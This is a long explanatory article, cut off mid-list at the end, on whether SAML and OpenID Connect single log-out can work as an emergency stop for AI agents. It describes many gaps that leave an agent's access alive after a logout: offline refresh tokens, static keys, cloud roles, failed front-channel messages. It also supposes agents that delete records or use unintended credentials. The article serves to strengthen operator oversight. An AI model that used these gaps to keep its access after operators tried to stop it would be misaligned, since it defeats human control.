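# Single sign-off as a kill switch for AI agents: can one logout end access to every connected system?

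## Single sign-on, single log-out and how AI agents get access

Single sign-on lets a person log in once to use many separate software systems. With single log-out, also called single sign-off, one logout ends the person's access to all of those systems. Both were first used for human employees and customers. Companies are now extending them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out in other systems, for example by sending an email or changing a customer's record.

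Suppose an operator notices an agent deleting records it has no business touching, and presses one button to log it out. What stops?

In March, Okta (2026), which sells login and access management software to businesses, announced a feature called Universal Logout for AI Agents. If an agent strays from its task, the company wrote, Okta can "instantly revoke all access tokens", and this "kill switch" deactivates the agent's access "across the entire enterprise ecosystem". The announcement came with a disclaimer that features not yet on sale might arrive late or not at all. Whether such a claim holds up depends on what a login leaves behind in each system and on whether the agent ever logged in.

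### What one login creates

OpenID Connect is a common standard for single sign-on. It is built on OAuth 2.0, a framework for giving one application limited access to data or functions in another. An identity provider authenticates the user and issues signed statements of the result to the connected systems, which are applications, databases, tool servers and APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another). In the standards, some of these systems are called "relying parties" or "service providers".

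Take an employee who opens a project-management application on a Monday morning. Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, set out the usual server-side login in eight steps:

1. The application prepares a login request, with its own identifier and a list of the access it needs.
2. It sends the request to the identity provider by redirecting the employee's browser there.
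3. The identity provider authenticates the employee, perhaps with a password, or finds that she is already logged in.
4. It obtains her consent, or relies on consent that an administrator gave earlier.
5. It sends her browser back to the application with an authorization code.
6. The application presents that code to the identity provider.
7. The identity provider returns an ID token and an access token, and sometimes a refresh token.
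8. The application checks the ID token and reads from it an identifier for the employee.

When the employee sees her list of projects, she thinks of herself as "logged in". At least three separate things, and often four, now give access, and they are stored in different places.

One is a session at the identity provider, which begins at step 3. A session is a system's own record that someone is logged in. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes sessions that rely on a shared secret. The service gives the user's software a secret, usually in a browser cookie, and then accepts possession of it as the sign that the same user is still there.

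The application then starts its own session, with its own secret and lifetime. According to *OpenID Connect Session Management 1.0* (De Medeiros, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022), this session usually starts when the application validates the ID token, which is step 8. In the sample response from Sakimura and colleagues, the ID token expires after 1,000 seconds, and they note that its expiry is unrelated to how long the session lasts.

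The access token is a credential that the application presents with each call to another service, such as the employee's calendar. It is usually short-lived; in the sample it lasts one hour. A refresh token lasts longer, and the application can exchange it for new access tokens without a new login. In the sample, the exchange returns another one-hour access token and a new refresh token, so the application can repeat the process. Curity's *OpenID Connect Authorization Code Flow*, a vendor's documentation, lists refresh token lifetimes ranging from hours to years.

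Single sign-on takes effect when the employee opens a second application. That application also redirects her browser to the identity provider, which finds the existing session at step 3 and completes the login without asking for a password. The second application now has its own session and its own tokens. After she has opened ten applications, there is one session at the identity provider, ten application sessions, and up to ten access tokens and ten refresh tokens, for a total of up to 31 separate objects that each give access to something.

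### Why ending one need not end the others

After step 8, the application can let the employee keep working without contacting the identity provider again, because it checks her cookie against its own records. The identity provider did not issue that cookie and cannot delete it. According to NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* ("IdP" is short for identity provider), ending a user's session at the identity provider does not necessarily end her sessions at the applications, and the two sides may notify each other of ended sessions but do not have to. Sessions at different applications are also independent of one another.

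An operator who closes only the application's session may also leave the separate session at the identity provider active. NIST points out that the identity provider can then confirm the user's identity to the application again without a fresh login. An agent that loses its session at one application this way could log straight back in.

Tokens are even less closely tied to a login session. NIST warns that an access token and its refresh tokens "could be valid long after the authentication session has ended". Sometimes this is intentional. OpenID Connect's offline access permission lets an application request a refresh token that keeps working when the user is not logged in. A nightly calendar sync needs this, and so does an agent that works while its owner sleeps. Cutting off a token also does not close a session. Applications can use an access token to fetch profile data from the identity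 provider, and NIST advises them not to end a user's session merely because that access has stopped working.

This separation mostly helps human users. Someone halfway through a long form should not lose it because the identity provider has an outage or its session has timed out.

### Single log-out

Single log-out means that one logout ends the sessions at all connected systems. Single sign-on does not automatically provide it. In its working notes, Internet2, a US research and education networking consortium, distinguishes between identity providers that ignore a logout request, those that end only their own session, and those that try to end every session. Internet2 advises providers of the second kind to tell users that they may still have active sessions elsewhere.

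To try to log a user out of every application, an identity provider needs to know which ones the user has opened. Shibboleth's *Sessions*, the documentation for a single sign-on system, lists this tracking as something an identity provider can do. The provider then has to get a message to each application, and protocols differ in how they do this. Ping Identity, another vendor, describes single log-out in SAML (an older single sign-on standard) as a way to leave all participating sites "nearly simultaneously". This excludes any system that never implemented the protocol.

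Even a participating system has to end its own session. A reply in *Logout specs are inconsistent in defining a session*, a discussion thread on the OpenID specifications, explains that each application keeps its session in its own way, in cookies, browser storage or database entries, and that the logout specifications do not cover what those entries are. In practice, a single log-out is therefore a batch of requests, and it succeeds to the extent that each recipient ends its own session.

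In *What Does Logout Mean?*, Jones and Allen (2018) found it telling that OpenID Connect had three different specifications for logout mechanisms. Mechanisms differ in whether they are reliable or only best-effort, whether they end the session at the identity provider, and which tokens they revoke. An operator who reads "logged out" on a dashboard learns little until she knows which kind of logout it refers to.

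### Four ways an agent gets access

So far the user has been a person. An agent may get access through that person's login, or it may never log in. Agents have four main routes to access, and a single agent can use several at once.

**A person's logged-in browser.** Some agents operate a browser directly, clicking and typing as the person would. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, gives OpenAI's Operator as an example. Such agents bypass the controls that organisations place on their APIs, and South considers it nearly impossible to tell their actions from the user's. This is because the service checks the session cookie, and the agent uses the person's cookie. This is the easiest case for single log-out, because the agent's access consists of ordinary sessions, which single log-out is meant to end. However, it also logs the person out.

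With **delegated tokens**, the person logs in and consents, and the agent's software takes the place of the application in the eight steps. The software receives an access token and often a refresh token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools, relies on OAuth for this. Logging the person out may leave the agent's tokens valid. South also reports that services often log an agent's calls the same way as the person's own, and recommends tokens that name both the person delegating authority and the agent using it. Such tokens would let an operator target the agent without affecting the person.

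An agent's access can depend on another credential besides the delegated one. An MCP server that receives the agent's request must make its own authenticated call to the final system, such as Salesforce or GitHub, and South notes that this step often depends on custom code. The agent acts through the credential used for that call, though it may never see it.

**The agent's own identity.** An organisation can also register the agent itself, as it would an employee. The agent then authenticates under its own name, with no person's session involved. Microsoft and Okta sell products for this. South also describes SPIFFE, a framework that issues short-lived cryptographic identity documents to programs and renews them automatically. An operator can stop the renewals, but a document the agent already holds may keep working until it expires. SPIFFE also depends on control of the infrastructure where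 the agent runs, so it is poorly suited to agents that work across several organisations.

A **static key** is an API key, password or similar secret that works until someone changes or deletes it. A developer puts the key in the agent's configuration, and the agent's software sends it with every call. No login takes place, so the identity provider has no session to end and may have no record that the agent exists.

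In an August announcement, Okta (2026) wrote that most agents reach company data through static API keys, one-off OAuth grants and custom integrations. The company gave no figure and sells an alternative, so I would treat the claim with some caution. If it is even roughly right, a plain logout would miss a good share of the agents now in use.

### What an emergency stop demands

NIST asks services to give users an easy way to log off when they have finished, particularly where others might access the device. In an ordinary logout, the user wants to leave and her own software helps her do it. An operator trying to stop an agent has neither advantage.

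The order to end an agent's access comes from someone other than the session's user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the human user from the operator, the organisation that configures the agent and supplies its credentials, and both from the agent and the services it calls. The paper calls for people to be able to intervene while the agent is still working. In practice, that person may be a security engineer who has never had the user's password or the agent's cookie, so a "log out" button inside the user's own session doesn't help her. She needs a way to identify the agent's sessions and tokens from outside and end them on her own authority. Logout already has a precedent for this, since Jones and Allen list account compromise and account termination among the reasons for one.

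The stop also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Under NIST's rules, the user's software erases or invalidates the session secret at logout. When the agent controls that software, logout depends on the agent removing its own access. This can fail even if the agent isn't hostile. It might have crashed halfway or be stuck in a loop, or there might be a second copy of the cookie on another machine. Some logout protocols send their messages through the user's browser, as de Medeiros and colleagues describe, and the agent may be operating that browser. To cut off access reliably, the systems that receive the agent's calls have to refuse them.

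The operator also has to be able to find out whether the logout worked. When someone logs out of a shared computer and one application out of ten misses the message, the user will probably never know, and usually no harm follows. If an agent is deleting records, the application that misses the message may be the one where it is deleting them. South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem where agents pass delegated authority along, and argues that an organisation must be able to verify that an agent's identity and permissions have been removed, since an agent that is still registered remains a dormant threat. A confirmation from the identity provider covers only the session there. If the agent has been through ten applications as the employee did, up to thirty other sessions and tokens are still unaccounted for, and the operator can find out whether they still work only from the systems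 that accept them.

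## Listing the agent's credentials and which of them a logout reaches

Before an operator can end an agent's access, she has to know which credentials provide it. If a credential is missing from her list, she will probably not cancel it, and the agent can keep using it after its other access has ended.

A fairly ordinary AI customer-support agent at an online shop might use seven kinds of credential. It works the help desk through an employee's logged-in browser, reads her calendar with a delegated token, and queries a search tool with a token that the tool itself issued. It authenticates to the order service under its own name, takes on a cloud role to fetch files, sends an API key with each refund, and logs in to the stock database with a username and password.

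### Building the list from both ends

One way to build the list is to start with the agent and work outwards, identifying at each step which credential opens the next system and where that credential is stored. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain of authority that runs from the user down to the services and includes any sub-agents the main agent starts. The software that holds the credentials may be separate from both the user and the agent. In the shop's case, the employee's laptop holds the browser cookie, the agent's server holds the API key, and a tool server may hold a password that appears nowhere in the agent's configuration. Sub-agents may add credentials of their own.

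Sometimes the agent holds almost no credentials itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes designs in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and makes the calls for the agent. An inventory of the agent's settings alone would be nearly empty, although the agent could still reach every system behind the intermediary.

The list should also cover everything the agent can reach, including systems nobody expects it to use. Zhou and Zhang explain that an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone gives it authority, and that it may pick a different tool after seeing some results. They add that two tasks running on the same model can have different identities and permissions. An operator therefore needs a separate list for each deployed agent rather than one list for all its Claude agents.

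The other way is to start with the connected systems and check which outside connections each one has accepted. Many have an administration page that lists these connections, and most keep login records. After the theft of credentials from a chatbot called Drift, described below, its owner, Salesloft, used its *Trust Center* to give customers the internet addresses of Drift's own servers. Customers could then treat any other address using a Drift credential as suspect. An operator can make a similar comparison before anything goes wrong, by checking each system's login records against her list for credentials she missed.

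For each credential, she needs to record the issuer and who can cancel it. It also helps to note what else depends on it. If three other programs share the agent's API key, whoever is on duty will hesitate to delete it.

### What a logout reaches

The table covers the usual kinds of credential. The last column assumes an ordinary logout at the identity provider, with no extra product that revokes tokens at the same time.

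| Credential | Issuer | Who can cancel it | Does a logout at the identity provider reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session at the identity provider | Identity provider | Its administrator, or the user | Yes |
| Application session | The application | The application's administrator, or the user | Only if the application takes part in single log-out and ends its own session |
| Delegated token from the identity provider | Identity provider | Its administrator, often the user too | Sometimes; tokens with offline access are meant to outlast the login |
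| Token an application issued itself | The application | The application's administrator, sometimes the user | Usually not |
| Agent's own client credentials | Identity provider, or the system where someone registered the agent | The administrator of that registration | No; there may be no user session to end |
| Cloud role credentials | Cloud provider | An administrator of the cloud account | No; they work until they expire or an administrator blocks them |
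| Static key | The service that accepts it | The key's owner, or an administrator of that service | No |
| Local database account | The database | The database administrator | No |

A single logout is not guaranteed to invalidate any of the shop agent's seven credentials. It is most likely to end the help-desk session, and it may also revoke the calendar token, depending on how the identity provider treats that token. The other five need separate action.

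**Tokens that an application issues itself** are easy to overlook because people often log in through the identity provider before creating them. *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, documentation from the search software company Elastic, covers connections between outside agents and Elastic's tools. It warns that removing a user from the identity provider does not automatically revoke that user's connections, and tells administrators to revoke them by hand when someone leaves. Logging a user out is therefore unlikely to disconnect their agent either.

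Elastic offers two levels of revocation. An administrator can revoke one person's connection, but that person can reconnect by repeating the authorization steps. The administrator can also revoke the client, which is the registration that the agent's software connects under. This ends every connection through that client and prevents new ones, so it also cuts off colleagues whose agents are working properly. In an emergency, I expect most operators would accept that disruption, at least for an hour or two.

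In Elastic's management interface, some staff can view connections but cannot revoke them, so an engineer on night duty who sees the agent's connection might have to wake a colleague to revoke it.

**Cloud roles** are sets of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited time. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, role credentials last one hour by default, and customers can raise the maximum to 12 hours. Credentials obtained by logging in through the identity provider stay valid for that whole period. Suppose the shop's agent takes on a 12-hour role at 9:00 and the operator logs it out at 9:05. Unless someone blocks the role, the agent can keep fetching files until 21:00. Some temporary AWS credentials last up to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*.

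An administrator can block a role's credentials before they expire with a policy that refuses any issued before a chosen time, but AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* notes that this policy doesn't affect requests signed with long-term keys. An agent that holds both would still have a working key to the same cloud account after losing the role. For people who sign in through AWS's access portal, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* treats blocking the active role, stopping the portal session and disabling sign-in as separate measures.

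**Static keys and local database accounts** involve no login at the identity provider, so someone with the right privileges has to cancel them at each service or database. Deleting a key from the agent's configuration is not enough, because other copies may exist. Changing a database password generally stops new logins but leaves open connections running, so the administrator may also have to close the agent's current connection.

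### Why an agent may have no user session

The shop's agent reaches the order service under its own name. In OAuth, the usual way to do this is the client credentials grant. The agent's software sends the identity provider its client identifier and proof that it is that client, such as a secret or a signed statement. The identity provider checks the proof and returns an access token, which the software presents to the order service.

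The identity provider authenticates the agent as a client and issues it a token, with no person or browser involved. This doesn't start a user login session, and the order service can accept the token without starting one either. A logout request has to identify a user or a session to end, and here the operator has neither, so the agent would continue to process orders even if she logged out every employee in the company.

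An administrator can disable the agent's registration or cancel its secret. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, although a token it already holds may work until it expires. Copies of an agent often share one registration, in which case either step affects all of them.

Some organisations instead give an agent an ordinary user account and have it log in as an employee would. The agent then has a session that a logout can act on. An agent can also have both a user account and client credentials, so the operator should check for both.

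### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 a theft of OAuth tokens forced several companies to work through a list like this in a hurry. Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, ran an AI chatbot on many corporate websites. It held tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. Salesloft reported that an intruder had entered Drift's cloud environment and taken the tokens.

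Although a thief held the tokens rather than a misbehaving agent, the defenders had much the same task as an operator who wants to stop an agent. They had to find and cancel every credential that one piece of software held.

According to Google's account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the intruder exported data from Salesforce customers from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. In its first notice, Salesloft announced that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, and told customers without a Salesforce connection that the issue did not affect them. Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out that the notice gave no sign that anyone had already stolen tokens.

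The reassurance was wrong. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the intruder also had tokens for Drift Email, a separate integration, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled Workspace's connection to Drift. The email tokens had apparently stayed valid for about eight days after the revocation at Salesforce. Google reported no misuse in that time, so the delay may, by luck, have done no harm. Elastic, which also used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

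Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) states that the company disabled Drift's entire connection, rather than just individual tokens, at 04:09 UTC on 28 August. Later that day it disabled all other Salesloft integrations, and on 7 September it restored those but not Drift. Salesloft added that Drift had also lost its connections to Slack and Pardot, two other Salesforce products. Disabling a whole connection is blunt, but it doesn't require Salesforce to know which tokens an intruder holds. Salesforce did this again in a later incident, when its *Security Advisory* announced that it had cut off an app called Klue Battlecards.

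Salesloft could deal with OAuth connections centrally. By the time it took Drift offline on 5 September, it had changed all the client keys it managed, and it reported that this had invalidated every affected token. It could not do the same for API keys, so customers who had used them to connect Drift to other applications had to revoke each key themselves, inside each application. This is the same division as in the table, between credentials that a central party can cancel and static keys that only the receiving service can refuse.

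Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, described its response as one of the affected customers. Salesforce and Salesloft notified it on 23 August, three days after they had revoked Drift's tokens. Cloudflare stepped up its response on 25 August. It disabled the Drift user account, revoked the integration's client ID and secrets, and disconnected every other third-party service from Salesforce, giving each one new secrets before reconnecting it. It then searched the stolen customer support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens. Cloudflare saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. A list of Drift's credentials would not have included these tokens, because nobody had issued them to Drift.

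A logout at a customer's identity provider would probably have had no effect at any point in this incident. Drift's tokens worked whether or not an employee was logged in, and its API keys were not tied to any login.

### Accounts outside the identity provider's records

Drift's customers knew they used Drift, but many accounts that belong to programs may not appear in any central record. Orchid Security's *The Identity Gap* (2026), a vendor's report, found that applications themselves set up and authenticate 67% of non-human accounts, without an identity provider or central directory. It also found that 57% of applications had no direct integration with a secure identity provider, and that 40% of all accounts belonged to users who no longer appeared in personnel records. The data came from applications at large organisations in North America and Europe between April 2025 and March 2026.

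These numbers call for caution, partly because Orchid sells tools for finding such accounts. SC Media's *Orchid Security adds AI agent controls to identity platform* (2026) reported in September that Orchid's product now includes a kill switch for agents. Orchid's report describes its data without giving the number of applications or organisations. The company is also inconsistent about at least one result. The report found unencrypted credentials in 36% of applications, but the press release, Orchid Security's *Two-Thirds of Nonhuman Accounts Are Unseen and Unmanaged* (2026), gave the figure as 36% of all credentials. Most "non-human accounts" probably belong to scheduled jobs and other conventional programs, so the 67% does not measure AI agents.

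Even if the true share were half this figure, a central logout would still miss a third of these accounts, and an agent that used one of them would keep its access.

Regular reviews would catch some of these accounts, but Sophos, another security vendor, reports that only 34% of organisations regularly audit or rotate service accounts and other non-human identities. Orchid Security also warns that agents take the most direct route available, even if it involves credentials nobody meant them to use. If that is right, even a carefully kept list may be incomplete.

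## Sending the logout through SAML or OpenID Connect

Once the operator has her list, she can order the logout. How the order reaches each system depends on the protocol that system used for the login, and one company may use both SAML and OpenID Connect. Both protocols were designed mostly for a person using a browser, which causes many of the difficulties with agents.

### SAML single logout

OASIS, the standards body behind SAML, published its single logout procedure in 2005. The identity provider coordinates the process, because it vouched for the user to each application. When an employee starts a single logout from the help desk, five steps follow:

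1. The help desk sends a logout request to the identity provider.
2. The identity provider works out which other applications have sessions based on the same login.
3. It sends each of those applications its own logout request.
4. Each application ends its session, if it can, and returns a response.
5. The identity provider sends a final response to the help desk.

An administrator can also start a logout at the identity provider. The process then begins at step 2 and skips step 5, since no application is waiting for a response. An operator stopping an agent would usually use this method.

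Each request names the user and can also name specific sessions. Under OASIS's core rules, if the request names no session, the application must end all of that user's sessions. An operator would want to leave the sessions out if she suspected that the agent was running in more than one place. The request can also give a reason, and one standard value means that an administrator wants to end the session. The reason doesn't change what the application has to do.

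The rules also cover a login already in progress. Suppose the agent is logging in to the help desk when the operator triggers the logout, and the identity provider's statement vouching for the agent arrives a second after the logout request. The help desk has to apply the logout to that statement too, as long as the user and any named session match and the request hasn't expired. Otherwise, an agent could get back in through a login it started just before the logout.

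SAML messages can travel between the identity provider and the applications through the user's browser (the front channel) or directly between servers (the back channel). OASIS recommends that applications start a logout through the browser if the user is present, because some applications keep the session only in a browser cookie and need the browser to send it. If an application starts the logout over the back channel, the identity provider has to use that channel for the other applications too, and may be unable to reach some of them.

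The final response has a main status code and sometimes a second code beneath it. If any application fails to confirm its logout, the identity provider has to add the second code "PartialLogout". The main code covers only the identity provider's own session, so it can still be "Success", and a monitoring script that checks only that code would then report success. Broadcom's *Status 22 and message Partial Logout*, a support article for its access management software, reproduces a response from November 2024 with this combination. The software also logged that it would not delete the session, so one incomplete logout had apparently left a further session open.

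When an administrator starts the logout, there is no final response, so she never receives the "PartialLogout" code. She can learn about the answers in step 4 only from the identity provider's screens and logs. *SAML V2.0 Asynchronous Single Logout Profile Extension Version 1.0* (La Joie and Cantor, 2012) extends the protocol so that whoever requests a logout can tell the identity provider not to reply. One of its examples is an administrator destroying a user's session. An identity provider told not to reply has to present the result itself, for example on a web page.

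### OpenID Connect logout

*OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0 incorporating errata set 1* (Jones and Bradley, 2023) explains how its method fits with OpenID Connect's other logout specifications.

In one specification, an application starts the logout by asking the identity provider to log the user out. According to a comment on Internet2's working notes, the application can send back the user's ID token as a hint about whom to log out. This suits a "log out" button inside an application, but an operator would normally start at the identity provider.

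Front-channel logout sends the logout request from the identity provider to the applications through the user's browser. Applications can support it fairly easily, since they often only have to clear their cookies and other data in the browser. It works only if the application's session in that browser is active.

In back-channel logout, the identity provider contacts each application's server directly, at a logout address the application registered in advance. The identity provider keeps track of which applications the user has logged in to, and at logout it sends each one a signed logout token in an HTTP POST request. Jones and Bradley encourage sending these requests in parallel, so that one slow server doesn't delay the rest.

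If the operator logged out the employee whose browser the shop's agent uses, the token for the help desk might contain the following, with the issuer and event name shortened from full web addresses.

```json
{
  "iss": "login.shop.example",
  "sub": "employee-4471",
  "aud": "help-desk",
  "iat": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796464920,
  "jti": "k7Qx2",
  "sid": "b52f-09",
  "events": { "backchannel-logout": {} }
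}
```

The `sub` field, short for "subject", identifies the user. The `sid` field identifies one session, meaning one browser or device where that user is logged in. A token must contain at least one of the two. If it has only `sub`, the application is meant to end all of the user's sessions. With `sid`, an operator may be able to log out the agent's browser and leave the employee logged in on her own laptop, provided the agent has a separate session and the operator knows which one it is. If the agent has copied its cookie to a second machine, both machines probably share one session, so ending it logs out both. If the agent has logged in twice, it has two sessions, and ending one leaves the other active.

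An application can also require a `sid` in every logout token. The identity provider then has to keep track of each of the agent's sessions there, because it can't end them all by sending only the user's name.

The `events` field marks the message as a logout order. It contains the name of the logout event, followed by an object that should normally be empty. The remaining fields give the issuer, the intended recipient, the times of issue and expiry, and a unique identifier for the token. Jones and Bradley advise setting the token to expire in at most two minutes, so that someone who captures it can't reuse it later, although the token in their example lasts an hour.

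### What the receiving application has to do

An application that receives a logout token first verifies its signature, issuer, recipient and times, and confirms that it names a user or session and contains the logout event. The token must not contain a `nonce` field, which stops anyone from passing it off as an ID token in a forged login. If a check fails, the application rejects the token and returns an error.

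If the token passes, the application has to find the sessions it refers to, clear everything it has stored about them and confirm that it succeeded. Jones and Bradley leave the method to each application. Finding the sessions can be hard because the message comes from the identity provider's server and doesn't include the user's cookie. An application that recognises users only by their cookies can't tell which session to end. It needs a list that links each `sub` and `sid` to its own sessions, and if it runs on several servers, it has to pass the logout on to all of them.

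The confirmation also doesn't prove that the application ended a session, because the logout counts as a success if the user is already logged out when the request arrives. An application with a faulty session list might therefore find no session to end and return the same confirmation while the agent kept working.

If a logout message seems to fail because of a temporary problem, such as a network outage, the identity provider may resend it, but should wait first to avoid overloading the application. Otherwise, it should not resend the message. This is reasonable for an ordinary logout, but an agent deleting records could delete quite a few during the wait.

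Some applications also act as identity providers for other systems. Jones and Bradley call it desirable for such an application to pass the logout on to those systems, but do not require it. An agent may therefore keep its access through a second identity provider after a correct logout at the first.

### The offline-access rule

For agents, the most serious limit is the rule for refresh tokens issued with offline access. Jones and Bradley write that these "normally SHOULD NOT be revoked" when a session ends, although refresh tokens issued to the session without offline access should be.

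Keeping offline access active after logout works well for employees. If logging out each evening cancelled the offline access that an employee's nightly calendar sync uses, she would have to reconnect the sync every morning and would probably stop logging out.

An agent that works unattended needs the same permission, so its longest-lasting token is often one that a logout is supposed to leave valid. Suppose the shop's agent reads the employee's calendar with a one-hour access token and an offline refresh token. The operator logs the employee out at 9:05. When the access token expires, the agent's software uses the refresh token to get a new access token, and it can do so again every hour. The agent is still reading the calendar at lunchtime, even though every system involved has followed the standard.

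In standards, "should not" is weaker than "must not", and "normally" weakens it further. An identity provider could therefore offer an emergency logout that also cancels offline tokens without violating the standard. But the standard provides no way to tell the receiving application that a logout is an emergency, so an operator's urgent order and an employee's end-of-day logout produce the same kind of token.

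An earlier draft of the specification included a note that left open whether to add an optional parameter, probably inside `events`, that would order the revocation of offline tokens. The OpenID Foundation's issue tracker entry *revoking offline_access refresh tokens* records that the note was removed before the specification became final, and the final version has no such parameter. Two companies could agree to add a field, but any other application that didn't understand it would have to ignore it.

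Until a common signal exists, the operator has to cancel offline refresh tokens separately, through token revocation or a security event.

### Where the messages fail with agents

Front-channel logout needs a browser, and an agent that calls APIs from a server may not have one. Even when the agent uses a browser, the operator is probably using a different one. Shibboleth's *SLOIssues*, an undated warning that the developers wrote for version 2 of their software, explains that when an administrator tries to end another user's session this way, her own browser visits each application without that user's cookies. In the shop's case, the help desk would not find the agent's session and so could not end it.

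Logout requests sent over the back channel bypass the browser, but the application still has to identify the session without a cookie. Shibboleth's developers suggest that an application either leave session management entirely to their software or keep its own list of sessions, indexed by an identifier that the software supplies. Both options require changes to the application, and the developers report that many application programmers were unwilling to make them.

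A front-channel logout can also stop partway. In one common arrangement, the browser visits the applications one after another, and each must send it back to the identity provider before it can visit the next. Auth0's *Federated Logout and Single Logout (SLO)* describes this process for SAML applications. If the third of ten applications is down, the browser stops at an error page, and the remaining seven never receive the logout request. Ping Identity warns users of PingFederate, its server software, that an error at one site may keep logout requests from reaching others. OASIS asks identity providers to keep trying the remaining applications, but they can't do so through the browser if it hasn't returned.

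The back channel requires the identity provider to be able to reach every logout address. Jones and Bradley point out that an application behind a firewall cannot receive messages from a public identity provider. This matters for agents because their tool servers often run on internal networks or on a developer's laptop. Such a server can complete a login by sending requests out to the identity provider, but may never receive the logout.

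A logout can also miss applications if the identity provider's list of visited applications is unavailable or incomplete. Some providers keep the list in a browser cookie, which an administrator's console wouldn't have. Shibboleth's identity provider can store the list on its server, but it deletes each entry after a set time because it has no information about how long the application's session will last. If an agent stays logged in for days, the entry could be deleted before the session ends.

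Support for all of this is optional. Unless an OpenID Connect provider's published settings list back-channel logout, other systems should assume that the provider does not offer it. An application that registers no logout address will never receive a logout message. Ping Identity notes that when a user signs off from a SAML application, its PingOne service does not send logout requests to OpenID Connect or Microsoft 365 applications opened in the same session. If the shop's help desk uses SAML and its calendar uses OpenID Connect, a logout from the help desk would not reach the calendar, even if both applications fully supported logout.

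Some systems also need someone to make a choice before logout can proceed. Microsoft's *Single Sign-Out SAML Protocol* explains that when several user sessions are active, the company's identity provider, Entra ID, lists them and waits for the user to choose one before continuing the logout. If an agent is running unattended, there may be nobody to choose, and if the agent is operating the browser, it would make the choice itself.

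An operator can check most of this before an emergency. For each application on her list, she can look up whether it has a logout address, which protocol it uses and whether the identity provider can reach it. If any of these is missing, a logout will have no effect on that application.

### Why Shibboleth's developers advise against relying on it

Shibboleth's developers have worked on single logout longer than most people. Their *LogoutConfiguration*, part of the documentation for the current version, says single logout "has no future" and describes it as a best-effort feature that nobody should treat as reliable or as a security measure.

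Ordinary browser settings can disable Shibboleth's single logout completely. So can a common protection that stops other sites from embedding an application's pages, because Shibboleth coordinates its logout messages through embedded frames. The software can show a green tick or a red cross for each application to indicate whether logout succeeded, but the developers expect many of these to be wrong and generally recommend hiding them from users. A false green tick could be worse than no information, because an operator might stop checking for sessions that are still open.

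Shibboleth lets an administrator log out another user, but only from the identity provider. The developers say this is "all that will ever be practical". The feature cancels the saved result of the user's login, so the user must log in again before the identity provider will sign them in to new applications. It does not affect applications that are already open. Documentation for version 4 of Shibboleth lists the feature as off by default.

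Even this limited feature took more than six years to arrive. Shibboleth's *Administrative logout features* (2016) is a request in the project's issue tracker for a way to cancel sessions, made because attackers who had logged in with stolen passwords could stay logged in after the victims changed them. The developers marked it resolved in August 2022.

Some of this pessimism comes from Shibboleth's setting. Universities use it to connect to many other organisations' services, and nobody can make them all rewrite their session handling. A company that builds its own applications can require each one to support back-channel logout and test the result. But few companies now own everything their agents use. Shibboleth's developers made this point about outsourcing years ago. The shop's agent relies on an outside help desk, calendar and payment service, much as a university student relies on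 services run by other organisations.

Some organisations also choose not to log people out everywhere. The University of Illinois' *Shibboleth, How to configure Shibboleth logout behavior*, last updated in 2021, tells application owners to end only their application's session and the one at the identity provider. The main reason is that a user who logs out in one browser tab could lose unfinished work in another. The university adds that some services, including cloud services, "won't listen to kill orders" from other applications.

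This is a sensible compromise for students writing essays, but an operator stopping an agent wants to interrupt unfinished work. If her organisation has adopted a similar policy, its ordinary logout button will, by design, leave most of the agent's sessions open, and she will need a separate emergency procedure.

### What researchers found in working services

*Logout in Single Sign-on Systems* (Suoranta, Tontti and colleagues, 2013) examined web services that staff and students at Aalto University in Finland used through Shibboleth. None of the services implemented single logout, and at least some sessions on the servers usually stayed active after logout.

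The failures differed from one service to the next. A system for course grades ended its own session but left the Shibboleth software's session on the same server open for up to eight hours, so a user who had just logged out could get back in without a password. A library portal ended the Shibboleth session but left its own open. The university's wiki attempted a SAML logout that the identity provider did not support.

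Suoranta and colleagues concluded that SAML's single logout was "too complex and contradictory" to work properly, partly because the rules did not make clear the order in which to end sessions. Their evidence only partly supports this, because the Shibboleth identity provider of the time couldn't send logout messages to applications. Logout would almost certainly have failed however good the protocol was. The study is better evidence that one application can hold many different sessions and that its developers can easily forget one.

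The researchers also proposed reversing the direction of the messages. Each application would check with the identity provider at regular intervals and log the user out if the user's session no longer existed. The identity provider would no longer need a list of applications or a way to reach them. This would help with tool servers behind firewalls, which can usually send requests out even when they can't receive them. The checks would add traffic, and each application could take up to one interval to detect a logout. The researchers acknowledged that the change would also break compliance with SAML.

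In a larger study, *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) tested 95 popular websites and mobile apps, using Facebook as the identity provider. They first acted as an attacker who had taken over someone's Facebook account and used it to enter her accounts on other services. They then acted as the victim and tried to remove the attacker's access. The victim could log out of Facebook or the service, change either password, withdraw the service's permission in Facebook, or end the service's active sessions if it offered that option.

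Of the 95 services, 89.5% gave users no way to end active sessions, and 71 (74.7%) gave them no way to recover from the attack. Logging out of Facebook did not end a session that an attacker already had at the service.

An operator who controls only the identity provider faces almost the same problem with an agent that has already logged in elsewhere. The figures are eight years old and cover consumer services. Business software may do better, since companies often want a way to remove access for staff who leave.

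Ghasemisharif and colleagues proposed an extension to OpenID Connect, which they called single sign-off:

1. The user changes her password at the identity provider and completes a second login check if she has one.
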